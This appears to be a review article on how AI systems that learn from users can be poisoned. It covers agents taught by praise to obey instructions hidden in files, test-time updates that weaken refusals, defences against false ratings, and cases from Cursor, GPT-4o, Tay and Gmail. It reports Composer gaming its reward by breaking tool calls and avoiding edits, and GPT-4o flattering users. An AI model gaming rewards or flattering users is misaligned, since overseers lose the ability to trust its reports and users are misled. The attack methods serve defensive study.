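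In the test, the user asked the agent only to report or summarise the contents of a new file or message, to which a stranger had added a similar instruction. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out that instruction. The researchers used five tasks, which involved creating files, sending messages and adding people to chat channels. Each task had 40 test items that the agent hadn't seen while learning.

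They ran the experiment three times, with the learning conversations in a different order each time. The table shows the average attack success rate over the five tasks.

| Model and what changed | Before learning | After, first run | After, second run | After, third run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, skills | 1.3% | 19.2% | 39.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, skills | 4.7% | 53.5% | 9.0% | 25.8% |
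| GPT-OSS-20B, skills | 11.0% | 38.5% | 34.0% | 50.5% |
| Inkling-Small, skills | 2.2% | 16.2% | 16.7% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, weights | 1.2% | 18.5% | 1.8% | 7.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, weights | 7.2% | 46.5% | 18.0% | 8.0% |
| Inkling-Small, weights | 3.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 9.5% |

The paper's headline figures come from the first run, in which the success rate rose by 14.0 to 48.8 percentage points with skills and by 3.0 to 39.3 points with weight updates. The direction of the effect is well supported, because the rate rose in all 21 comparisons, but its size is not. Across all three runs, the average rise was about 29 points with skills and about 10 with weight updates, and two of the nine rises with weight updates were below one point. Updating weights through reinforcement learning looks considerably more dangerous in the first run than in the other two.

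In a separate test, Qwen3.8-27B with MetaClaw followed none of the strangers' instructions before learning and 60% of them after only three conversations.

A user might notice only that the agent had improved. On one task, GPT-OSS-20B had to send a colleague a summary of an email. Learning raised the share of summaries it delivered from 44.2% to 97.5%, but in 62.5% of the conversations it also added someone to a chat channel, following an instruction in the email.

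### Why the praise misleads

In every learning conversation, the file contained an instruction and the user gave permission to follow it. The agent therefore couldn't tell from the praise which of the two mattered, because "do what the file says" and "do what the file says if the user asks" would have earned the same praise every time. Wang and colleagues call confusing these two rules "authorization conflation."

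They tested this explanation with MetaClaw, Qwen3.8-27B and the task of creating a file.

| Conversations the agent learned from | Strangers' instructions followed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 12 with praise for doing the file's task at the user's request | 35.8% |
| The same 12 requests, with criticism for doing the task | 0% |
| 12 with praise for reporting files that contained no task | 0% |
| 12 with praise for doing the task, and 12 with praise for reporting files that contained no task | 35.0% |
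| 12 with praise for doing the task, and 12 with praise for leaving a task alone when the user hadn't asked for it | 5.8% |

Adding ordinary reading to the mix made almost no difference. Files without instructions don't show the agent how to treat an instruction the user hasn't approved. Only the examples in the last row distinguish the two rules, because they contain an instruction without permission. Other requests therefore help only if they include something the agent should leave alone. This answers the most obvious objection to the study, that real users don't spend all their time asking agents to follow instructions in files.

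The drop from 35.8% to 5.8% is less certain than it looks. Wang and colleagues tested each of those two agents 120 times, but they created only one set of skills for each condition. In the three main runs, the same model, task and method produced success rates of 0%, 95.0% and 62.5%, depending on which skills MetaClaw wrote, so the 5.8% could be partly luck. They also didn't test whether examples of restraint work when the agent learns by changing its weights.

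The text of the skills is separate evidence for the explanation. One skill written for GPT-OSS-120B applied whenever "a file contains embedded instructions" and told the agent to turn them into a checklist and carry them out. It didn't mention the user's permission. With that library, the agent followed 87.5% of the strangers' instructions. Four of the 60 libraries from the main experiment included a rule to ask the user first. Agents with those four followed none of the strangers' instructions and still completed at least 94% of the tasks the user had approved.

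Even a skill on an unrelated topic could do harm. In one library, all six skills that reached the agent were about formatting replies, but each used an example in which the agent had created a file because of an instruction in another file. The agent followed 45.0% of the strangers' instructions. OEP and SkillPoison rely on the same weakness, which is that a summary keeps the action that worked but drops the condition that made it right.

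The habit could also extend to actions the agent had never practised. Wang and colleagues combined seven of the worst skills and tested 27 harmful instructions, such as deleting files or posting false announcements. The agent carried them out in 119 of 162 conversations, compared with 1 of 162 without the skills. This is close to a worst case, because the researchers chose the skills by hand and kept instructions that had looked promising in an earlier test. However, one unedited library written by MetaClaw led the agent to add an outsider to a confidential channel in all six attempts.

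A standard precaution helped only partly. The researchers put markers around everything the agent read from files and told it not to follow instructions between the markers unless the user had asked. This cut the attack's success rate from 97.5% to 47.5% for an agent that had learned skills, and from 95.0% to 37.5% for one whose weights had changed. Before learning, neither agent followed any of the instructions in the files, with or without the markers. A company that tested its agent for this attack only before release would have concluded it was safe.

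No real users took part in these experiments. The script praised every completed task in the same words, and the learning lasted for at most a few hundred conversations. Real people often say nothing when a task goes well, and they would sometimes notice an unwanted action and complain. Criticism for doing the file's task kept the rate at 0%, but in that case the user had asked for the task and the script complained every time.

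### Learning from the user's words within one session

A model can also change its weights without any praise or rating. In test-time learning, it trains on the text it receives. After answering a message, it adjusts an adapter so that it would have predicted the words of that message better. This can help the model deal with an unfamiliar subject or style of writing, but it also lets the user choose what the model trains on.

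Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, tested whether this makes a model easier to talk into answering harmful requests. They imagined a chat service that updates an adapter after each message, keeps it for the rest of the session, and then throws it away. The size of each update depends on how surprising the message is. If the n words or parts of words in the message are x₁ to xₙ, the surprise is

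$$s = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

and the service multiplies the training loss by

$$w = \lambda\, e^{\,s-\tau}$$

if s is above a threshold τ, and skips the message otherwise. With the main settings of λ = 0.1 and τ = 0, a message with a surprise of 2 gets a weight of 0.74 and one with a surprise of 3 gets a weight of 2.0.

Feng and colleagues prepared 100 sequences of 12 messages, each ending in a different harmful request. They sent every sequence to the same model twice, once with updates after the first 11 messages and once without. The model never trained on the final request. Another language model rated how fully the answer to that request complied, from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counted as a success. The table shows the success rates for one answer and for the best of ten randomly sampled answers.

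| Model | One answer: no updates → updates | Best of ten: no updates → updates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 72% | 67% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% → 63% | 69% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% → 31% | 20% → 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% → 23% | 19% → 43% |

Updating raised the attack success rate by an average of 13.00 percentage points for one answer and 22.25 points for the best of ten. The two Qwen models complied with at least half of the requests even without updates, so most of their failures came from the conversation alone. The updates made a bigger relative difference to Llama and Gemma, which refused more often.

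To check whether training on any text would weaken the model's refusals, the researchers kept the conversations the same but trained the adapter on different text after each message: harmless messages on the same topic, harmful messages on a different topic, or harmless messages on unrelated topics. Each replacement removed most of the increase, leaving success rates within 8 points of those without updates for one answer and within 11 for the best of ten. The effect therefore came from what the model trained on, and neither the topic nor the harmful content alone was enough to cause it.

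The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the weights, because a model that changes during a conversation also gives different answers, which become part of its later input. Feng and colleagues separated the effects of the weights and the conversation for Qwen3-8B, using a slightly different threshold. When they combined the updated adapter with the conversation from the session without updates, the success rate for one answer rose from 59% to 66%. With both the adapter and the conversation from the updated session, it reached 73%. About half of the increase therefore came directly from the weights, and the rest depended on what the model had already said.

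The effect was also narrow. An adapter trained during one session hardly helped with the harmful requests from the other 99. With two other published methods for composing the messages, updating did not consistently help, and with one of them it lowered Gemma's best-of-ten rate by 16 points.

An existing filter flagged all 100 sequences before the final request, on average between the sixth and seventh messages. A method for detecting unsafe changes in the adapter itself missed all 73 successful attacks on Qwen3-8B. Since the service discards the adapter at the end of the session, the attacker changes only the copy of the model that is answering them. A service that kept the adapter, or shared it between users, would carry the change into other conversations, but Feng and colleagues didn't test one.

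## How can a system learn from users it cannot trust?

A provider that ignores all ratings protects its model from malicious ones but loses what honest users can teach it. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* that users' feedback should match what they want more closely than data that researchers design. Most defences therefore try to keep the honest feedback while limiting what a dishonest user can do.

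### Limits on each account

The simplest defence is to cap how many ratings from each account go into training. Hillel and colleagues found that 100 poisoned ratings clearly affected multiple-choice answers. If the provider used at most five ratings per account, an attacker would need 20 accounts to supply that many.

A cap on ratings per account helps more when accounts are expensive. The 20 accounts needed for the attack would cost $400 if each required a $20 subscription, but almost nothing if each required only an email address. In that case, the cap would mainly stop attackers who are unwilling to open more accounts. Collecting more honest feedback doesn't replace the cap, because the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings rather than their share of the total. If the cap reset with each round of training, an attacker could also submit 100 ratings from one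 account over 20 rounds, although later training might weaken the effect of the early ones.

The cap also discards honest feedback. Suppose 1,000 people give two ratings each and 50 enthusiasts give 100 each. A cap of five ratings per person keeps 2,250 of the 7,000 ratings, and all the discarded ratings come from the enthusiasts.

### Judging users as well as ratings

Ju and colleagues tested whether a system could find malicious users from their labels. They trained a small language model to recognise unsafe messages, using 200 messages that simulated users had labelled safe or unsafe. Each user supplied about ten messages. Half of the users were "helpers", who labelled everything correctly, and the rest were "trolls" of one of six kinds:

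- Standard trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time.
- Master trolls did the same, but with messages that were hard to classify.
- Lazy trolls often labelled at random.
- Safe trolls marked everything as safe.
- Unsafe trolls marked everything as unsafe.
- Gaslight trolls supplied only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise, and marked them as safe.

To check the labels, the researchers split the data into parts. For each part, they trained a model on the other parts and compared its predictions with the users' labels. One defence removed every label the model disagreed with. Another removed all of a user's data if the model disagreed with too many of that user's labels. A third removed all data from the worst users, then removed suspicious labels from the rest. The table shows the final model's error rate on clean test data, where guessing would give 50%.

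| Trolls in the data | No defence | Remove labels | Remove users | Remove both | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Standard | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

It helps to consider a user's labels together. Suppose the checking model disagrees with 20% of honest users' labels and 80% of trolls' labels, with independent errors. If the provider removes every disputed label, it loses 20% of the honest ones. If each user has given ten labels and the provider instead removes users with more than half their labels in dispute, it wrongly removes 0.6% of honest users and misses 3.3% of trolls. With five labels per user, both figures rise to 5.8%. A tight cap on the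 number of labels per account therefore makes accounts harder to judge.

None of the defences helped against gaslight trolls, and most made things worse. Ju and colleagues suggest that the checking model performed poorly because nobody had labelled messages of that kind correctly. The coin-flip attack raises the same problem, because honest users don't rate sentences about wags and so provide no correct labels for them.

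The best defence also wasted data, since 46% of the examples it removed against standard trolls were not troll examples. It is also an extreme case for half the users to be trolls, and a provider with fewer trolls would gain less by accepting this loss.

In a smaller test, Ju and colleagues used 527 messages from real conversations with Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. As before, considering a person's other messages made it easier to identify poor ones. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on the filtered data, so this test supports the detection method but doesn't show that it improves learning.

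### Trust scores for people's preferences

Newer methods estimate how far to trust each rater while learning what the raters prefer. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each rater k a trust score α. If R is the reward the system has learned for a behaviour, the probability that rater k prefers behaviour i to behaviour j is

$$P_k(i \text{ over } j) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,[R(i)-R(j)]\big)$$

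A positive α means that the rater tends to prefer behaviour with a higher reward. If α is near zero, the ratings look random and have little influence. If α is negative, the rater consistently prefers behaviour with a lower reward, and the system reverses those ratings to get useful information from them.

Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the ratings alone can't establish which group of users is honest. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by majority. They start with equal trust in every user and a reward of zero for every behaviour, so the first update follows the larger group.

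They tested this with simulated raters, 200 times for each group:

| Raters | Learned the correct ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 honest, 1 random | 100% |
| 3 honest, 1 adversarial | 100% |
| 1 honest, 3 adversarial | 0% |

With ten raters, the method was correct about 99% of the time when honest raters outnumbered adversarial ones, and near chance when the numbers were equal. Accuracy also depended on the initial rewards. When these were large and random, the method learned the correct ranking from three honest raters and one adversary only 36% of the time.

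Cheap accounts threaten this defence because they can let an attacker outnumber the honest raters. The attacker then outvotes them and also makes the system reverse their ratings. An attacker is unlikely to outnumber all the users of a popular chatbot, but may need to outnumber only the few who rate answers on an obscure subject.

An attacker can also behave well most of the time. When Hosseini and colleagues had an adversary reverse only a quarter or half of its ratings at random, its trust score ended up near zero or slightly positive. A single score per person can't represent someone who rates everything honestly except one chosen falsehood.

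For language models, *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of both raters and individual labels during training and gives unreliable labels less weight. It raised models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares their answers, by up to 7.0 percentage points. That result concerns noisy and inconsistent feedback rather than deliberate attacks. An attacker's false ratings all bias the model in the same direction, so they don't partly cancel out as random mistakes do.

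*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes a defense against deliberate attacks that removes, or gives less weight to, the K comparisons whose labels would affect training most if flipped. In the simple model of DPO described earlier, a flip shifts the gradient by β times d, the difference between the features of the two responses. If removing comparisons halves the largest d, an attacker needs at least twice as many flips to produce the same total shift.

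The provider loses some honest data this way, because a comparison that could do great harm if mislabeled can also teach the model a lot when labeled correctly. The method also deals with flipped labels in an existing dataset, whereas a malicious user adds new ratings to their own prompts.

### A guarantee against an attacker who reacts

If a provider updates its model often, an attacker can watch how the model changes and adjust the next false rating. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper limit on the average damage any such attacker can do in the long run.

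The approach resembles planning attacks on frozen agents, in which the attacker treats the victim as part of a Markov decision process. A learning victim's weights θ change, but the rule for updating them stays the same, so the weights can serve as the state and the attacker's next data point z as the action.

The guarantee assumes that each new data point comes from the attacker with a fixed probability ε, and that the attacker must choose it from a permitted set. The attacker may know the weights at every step. Let ℓ(θ) be the damage the attacker wants to maximise, and let λ(θ) be any function with limited values. If θ′ stands for the weights after the next update, the certificate is

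$$C = \max_{\theta,z}\big(\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta)\big)$$

The damage at any step is therefore at most C plus the current λ minus the expected next λ. When we add up many steps, each λ cancels with the one from the step before, except at the two ends. Dividing by the number of steps shrinks these two remaining terms toward zero as the number of steps grows, so the long-run average damage can't exceed C. Every choice of λ gives a valid limit, and the defender looks for one that gives the lowest limit.

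For example, suppose a system keeps a running estimate θ of an answer's quality from ratings z between −1 and 1. Honest ratings average 0, and each new rating moves the estimate a small way η towards it:

$$\theta' = (1-\eta)\theta + \eta z$$

The attacker wants to maximize θ, so ℓ(θ) = θ. With λ(θ) = θ/η, every term cancels except εz, which is at most ε. If 5% of the ratings are false, the attacker can't raise the estimate by more than 0.05 on average, regardless of when the false ratings arrive.

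The calculation is much harder for real learning systems. Bose and colleagues did it for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They also tried it on HelpSteer, a public dataset of ratings of language models' answers, by converting each prompt and answer into 30 features and training a linear reward model to predict the ratings for helpfulness and correctness. Both the certificates and simulated attacks indicated that poor choices of learning rate and regularisation (a penalty on large weights) left the reward model vulnerable. Other choices gave much safer limits, so a provider could use the certificate to choose its settings.

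This certificate is far from a guarantee for a chatbot. It covers the reward model, not a language model trained on the reward model's scores. It also limits only the average damage, so an attacker could do more for a while. Like the guarantees for corruption-robust bandits, it requires a limit on the false data, but an attacker could raise ε by opening many cheap accounts. On a subject that nobody else rates, ε could be close to 1. The provider must also define damage in advance. If it uses the average error over all prompts, one false claim about a wag will hardly count.

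### Testing an updated model before release

A general benchmark has the same weakness. Suppose it has 1,000 questions, one of which is about wags. If an attack raises the chance of a wrong answer to that question from 5% to 65%, the overall score falls by only 0.06 percentage points. Most benchmarks would have no question about wags. Even when Hillel and colleagues wrote falsehoods directly into the training data, the model's score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

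A targeted test would need questions about the right subject, in the right form, and with the trigger if there is one. For example, open questions alone would have missed the coin-flip attack's effect on multiple-choice answers about wags.

The provider doesn't know the attacker's subject, but the questions in the new ratings offer clues. It could ask the model those questions before and after the update and inspect any answers that changed. This would have a good chance of catching the stronger coin-flip attack, whose prompts contain the target question. This check would be less useful if the harm appeared in a different kind of request, as when praise for completing tasks in files taught agents to obey strangers. The provider can write a test in advance for a known danger like this, but must run it after every update.

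### Screening, records and rollback

A provider can also screen conversations before using them for an update. Screening works best when the text is openly harmful, as in Feng and colleagues' experiments. It would do little against the OEP attack, whose solutions were all correct. Checking for repeated prompts would stop a careless attacker, but Hillel and colleagues found that varying the wording of the coin-flip instruction did not significantly change the attack's success in multiple-choice tests.

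An agent that learns by writing skills should screen the original records as well as the finished skills, because summarising can hide an attack, as it did in the SkillJack experiments.

If screening fails, the provider needs to know where each lesson came from. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists manipulated feedback as a threat to deployed applications and argues for detailed logs that investigators can use after an attack. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats versioned records and a way to roll back changes as basic components of an agent. It also recommends removing personal data from logs where necessary, which could make it harder to trace a false rating to an account.

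A provider can roll back a skill or memory by deleting one entry, as long as it has a link from each source record to every skill written from that record. Model weights have no separate entry to delete, so the provider has to restore an earlier version of the model and repeat the later training without the false ratings.

Suppose a company trains on 10,000 ratings a day and discovers after 30 days that 100 of the 300,000 ratings were false. If it only restores the old model, it loses what the model learned from the other 299,900. If it kept the ratings and recorded who gave each one, it can remove the attacker's and train again, but this takes a month's computing. Even then, some of the remaining ratings are for answers that the poisoned model wrote, so the result may differ from what the model would have learned without the attack. Rollback also cannot undo the harm from answers that people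 have already used.

### Honest users who look like attackers

All these ways of judging users need some idea of what an honest rating looks like. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that the usual quality checks don't suit preference data, because people differ and there is no correct label to compare their choices with. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) deals with this by assuming that a true preference lies behind the disagreements and estimating how often each person reports it, so someone who honestly prefers something else will look unreliable.

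Trust scores that can be negative harm honest minorities more than filtering does. Suppose 80 people prefer short answers and 20 consistently prefer long ones. A filter would only ignore the 20, but Hosseini and colleagues' model would tend to give them negative scores and treat their votes for long answers as evidence for short ones. Its formula can't distinguish an honest minority with opposite tastes from a group of attackers.

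A system could learn what different groups of users want instead of looking for a single answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes differences between users in datasets such as PRISM as a scientific signal rather than a nuisance. But an attacker needs fewer fake accounts to change what the system learns about a smaller group.

Another approach is to check whether each person's ratings are consistent with their own other ratings, rather than with other people's. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from human feedback data. This reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many inconsistent answers don't express real preferences, so removing them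 could improve the data. But because the filter changes so many results, it needs as much scrutiny as the ratings it removes.

A consistency check is fairer to people with unusual but stable opinions because they pass it, but an attacker who upvotes the same falsehood every time also passes.

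## Do the laboratory attacks carry over to deployed systems?

To poison a product just by using it, an attacker needs a product that learns from its users. Most companies publish little about whether theirs do. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has explained its methods in more detail than most. (SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, as Cursor (2026) announced, and renamed the tool Grok Build that November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).)

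### Products that learn from their users

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how the company trains the model on these decisions. In a simplified version of the scheme, the model gets a reward of 0.75 when a user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns an average of

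$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model learns to show only suggestions that users will accept at least a quarter of the time.

The method requires data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. The model handled over 400 million requests a day. The version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

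The reward formula gives a rough idea of what dishonest users could do. Suppose honest programmers would accept a bad line of code 10% of the time. If a share q of the people who see the line always accept it, the acceptance rate is 0.1(1 − q) + q, which passes 25% once q is above one sixth. It would be hard to supply a sixth of all responses to a common piece of code, but if only 30 people see a suggestion for some obscure library, six accounts would be enough. The attackers would also have to get the model to suggest the line, which *LLM Hypnosis* did with a coin flip. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on what the model could show next, so the true threshold would differ.

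Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. The company collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs its standard tests and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

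It isn't clear whether Cursor still trains models this way. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training on artificial tasks and written hints. Its *Introducing Grok 4.6*, the August 2026 account of a model built with SpaceX's AI division, describes artificial tasks but not hints. Neither mentions rewards from live users. By November, the product's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, no longer listed Composer among its models. But in September the company's terms still allowed it to train on prompts and editor actions from users who had turned off its privacy mode, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents.

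Under a policy that started on 24 April, GitHub also trains models on interactions with its coding assistant, Copilot, from people on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opt out. Business and Enterprise customers are excluded. The data includes suggestions that users accepted or changed, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the comments and documentation that users write. If GitHub trains its models to imitate this text, a malicious user could write the poisoned examples word for word, as the attackers in Souly and colleagues' experiments did. This would give the user more control than voting on the model's own answers. GitHub doesn't specify how it uses each kind of data, what it filters out or how often it updates its models.

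Recommenders have learned from users for much longer, and MSN's was already updating continuously from clicks in 2016. Many chat assistants now also save facts about each user and consult them in later conversations. The saved facts change how the assistant responds to that user, but not the weights that all users share.

### Composer's broken tool calls

Cursor's agent Composer found flaws in its reward system without an attacker's help. Composer acts through tool calls, which are commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer then learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward.

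When the agent was likely to fail, breaking the tool call gave it a higher expected reward than trying. Suppose the reward was 1 for success and −1 for failure. An agent with a 30% chance of success would expect 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 from trying, and 0 from breaking the tool call. Tab's reward works the same way, since showing nothing earns 0 and showing a poor suggestion earns less than 0 on average. Cursor wanted Tab to hold back, but it had given Composer the same option by accident. It fixed this by counting broken tool calls as failures.

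Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people supply the rewards, because someone who wants to finish a task will react badly to a model that only appears to help. They describe each such failure as a kind of bug report. This argument assumes that users want the model to do well, and the post doesn't cover users who want it to fail. The monitoring that caught the clarifying questions would also be a weak defence against those users. It can reveal a drop in the overall rate of edits, but an attack on one obscure library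 would hardly change that rate.

The large batches behind Cursor's updates may give some protection. Jackson and colleagues say that each update needs a large batch of user rewards because the rewards are noisy. If an update follows the batch average, 200 false responses among a million have only 0.02% of the weight. Hillel and colleagues found that the number of false ratings matters more than their share, but in their experiments, adding clean examples presumably added more updates, so the poisoned examples kept most of their original influence. The finding may therefore not carry over to a system like Cursor's. Nobody has published a test of this.

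Fast updates also let an attacker find out within hours whether a false response had any effect, and adjust the next one. At five hours per cycle, an attacker could make more than 30 attempts in a week. But the developer also gets new honest data every cycle, and can correct a bad version just as quickly.

### Honest ratings and a flattering model

Ordinary users' ratings can help change a major commercial model, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in 2025 shows. In late April, the company updated the model, then the default in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which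 had been keeping the flattery in check. It also noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

There was no attacker in this case. OpenAI also made other changes in the same update, including some related to memory and newer training data, and thought the changes may have combined to cause the flattery. Its account therefore doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

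The episode also differs from a poisoning attack in that large numbers of honest people liked flattering answers, so their votes all favoured a behaviour that appears in almost every conversation. If a few attackers had wanted something that most users disliked, honest users would have voted against it.

OpenAI's pre-release tests, including a trial with a small group of users, had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. A change can therefore pass the usual release checks even when it affects most conversations.

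### Tay, spam and fake visits

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the most famous case of users corrupting an AI system, but it is uncertain whether Tay learned anything from them. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist and other offensive messages. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, a vice-president at the company, blamed a coordinated attack by users who exploited a vulnerability, but he didn't say what the vulnerability was.

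Press reports at the time described people telling Microsoft's chatbot Tay to repeat their words. A bot that repeats a sentence on request may not have learned it, in which case it would respond normally to the next person. Tay also seemed to send other offensive messages without such a request, which would be consistent with it having learned from users, but Microsoft never published the technical details needed to tell whether it had. Tay is therefore weak evidence of poisoning, though it is good evidence that strangers will organise to attack a public chatbot within hours.

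Lee also said that XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, had about 40 million users. Ordinary use on that scale hadn't prepared the company for a hostile group, just as years of ordinary games hadn't revealed KataGo's blind spot.

The attacks on Gmail's spam filter were much closer to the false ratings in *LLM Hypnosis*. The filter learns partly from people who mark messages as spam or legitimate. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, reported in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that the most advanced spammers regularly marked huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate to mislead the filter. He counted at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

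These attackers changed the filter's training labels using a button that anyone with an account can press. Google didn't report whether the filter's accuracy fell, so we know that people attempt such attacks but not whether they succeed. A spam filter also only classifies messages, whereas an agent chooses what to do next. Spammers gain whenever a message gets through, and they can check the result by writing to an account of their own. Someone who upvotes a chatbot's false answer would have to wait for the next version to see whether it worked, and might earn nothing from it.

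Researchers have shown that attacks on live recommenders can work. In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (2017), Yang, Gong and Cai studied sites where each item's page lists the other items that the most visitors have viewed along with it, usually after adjusting for popularity. An attacker repeatedly visits a popular item and the target item together until the target appears on the popular item's list.

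The attacker has a limited number of fake visits and must decide where to use them. Suppose the attacker can make 1,000. Getting onto the list of a page with 10,000 daily readers takes 900 visits, while getting onto the lists of ten smaller pages with 2,000 daily readers each takes 100 visits per page. The smaller pages are the better choice because together they reach up to 20,000 readers. Yang and colleagues treated this choice as an optimisation problem and tested the resulting attacks on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn.

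This attack does teach the system something false, because the fake visits enter its counts and change what other people see. The attacker needs only an ordinary visitor's access, and the victims were real systems. But the tests are nine years old, and, as *The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, 2026) points out, commercial platforms keep their current combinations of methods secret.

Xing and colleagues study a newer problem, in which the user whom the recommender learns about is itself an AI agent managing somebody's social media account. Their simulated platform gives each post a score,

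$$\text{score} = \text{similarity to the user's profile} \times (1 + \text{average similarity to recently liked posts})$$

where "recently" means the last five posts the agent liked. The attacker knows the user's profile and publishes a chain of posts, beginning with some that suit the user and drifting away in small steps. Each like makes the next step easier to reach. For example, a clean post with a similarity of 0.80 to the profile and 0.56 to the liked posts scores 0.80 × 1.56 = 1.25. A poisoned post with a profile similarity of only 0.68 but a similarity of 0.95 to the liked posts scores 0.68 × 1.95 = 1.33, so it ranks higher.

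In the experiments, the recommender showed poisoned posts that would have been too dissimilar to the profile to appear on their own. The attack changes only the list of recent likes, which five likes of other posts would replace, but the agent has less chance to like other posts once its feed is full of poisoned ones. The simulation favors the attacker because it adds 200 poisoned posts to 2,000 ordinary ones and leaves out other users' activity and the age and popularity of posts. It is weaker evidence about a real platform than Yang and colleagues' older tests.

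### Links that write to an assistant's memory

By 2026, companies were trying to influence what people's AI assistants remember. Microsoft (2026) found this while examining links to AI assistants in email traffic. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. Some of these requests also include an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. If the assistant saves this instruction, it may later treat it as the user's own preference.

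Over 60 days, Microsoft found at least 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses promoting themselves. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Free software for making such buttons was already available, and its promoters advertised it as a way to get AI assistants to cite websites more often.

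The memory attacks in the laboratory exploited the same channel. An entry that an assistant saves today can affect its answers weeks later, after the user has forgotten clicking the button. But each link affects only the person who clicks it, so the company needs many people to click, whereas in MINJA and OEP one user's queries poisoned a memory that others shared.

Microsoft's figures count only attempts. The company demonstrated that a button on an invented website could create a memory entry, but didn't report how many people clicked on the real links, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether any later recommendation changed. It also found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Microsoft's examples of a ruined business and a biased investment decision are imagined.

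The count may understate how common the practice is, because Microsoft looked at links in email and most such buttons are probably on web pages. Microsoft also has an interest in publicising the threat, since it sells security software and included instructions for using it to find these links. This is a reason to be cautious about its description of the danger, but there is no obvious reason to doubt the number of links.

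### Pages that an assistant only reads

Someone can also influence an assistant's answers by planting text on a web page that it is likely to find. This attack doesn't require the assistant to learn, since it uses the page in an answer without changing its weights or saved memory. If the website's owner removes the text, later searches will stop returning it once the search engine re-indexes the page.

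In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that run many web searches and write a report with sources. They gave several agents 176 questions on 11 topics and found that different questions often led to the same few pages, many of which anyone could edit or comment on. One agent retrieved the same YouTube page for all 11 questions in a set of product comparisons. An attacker therefore doesn't have to guess what a particular user will ask.

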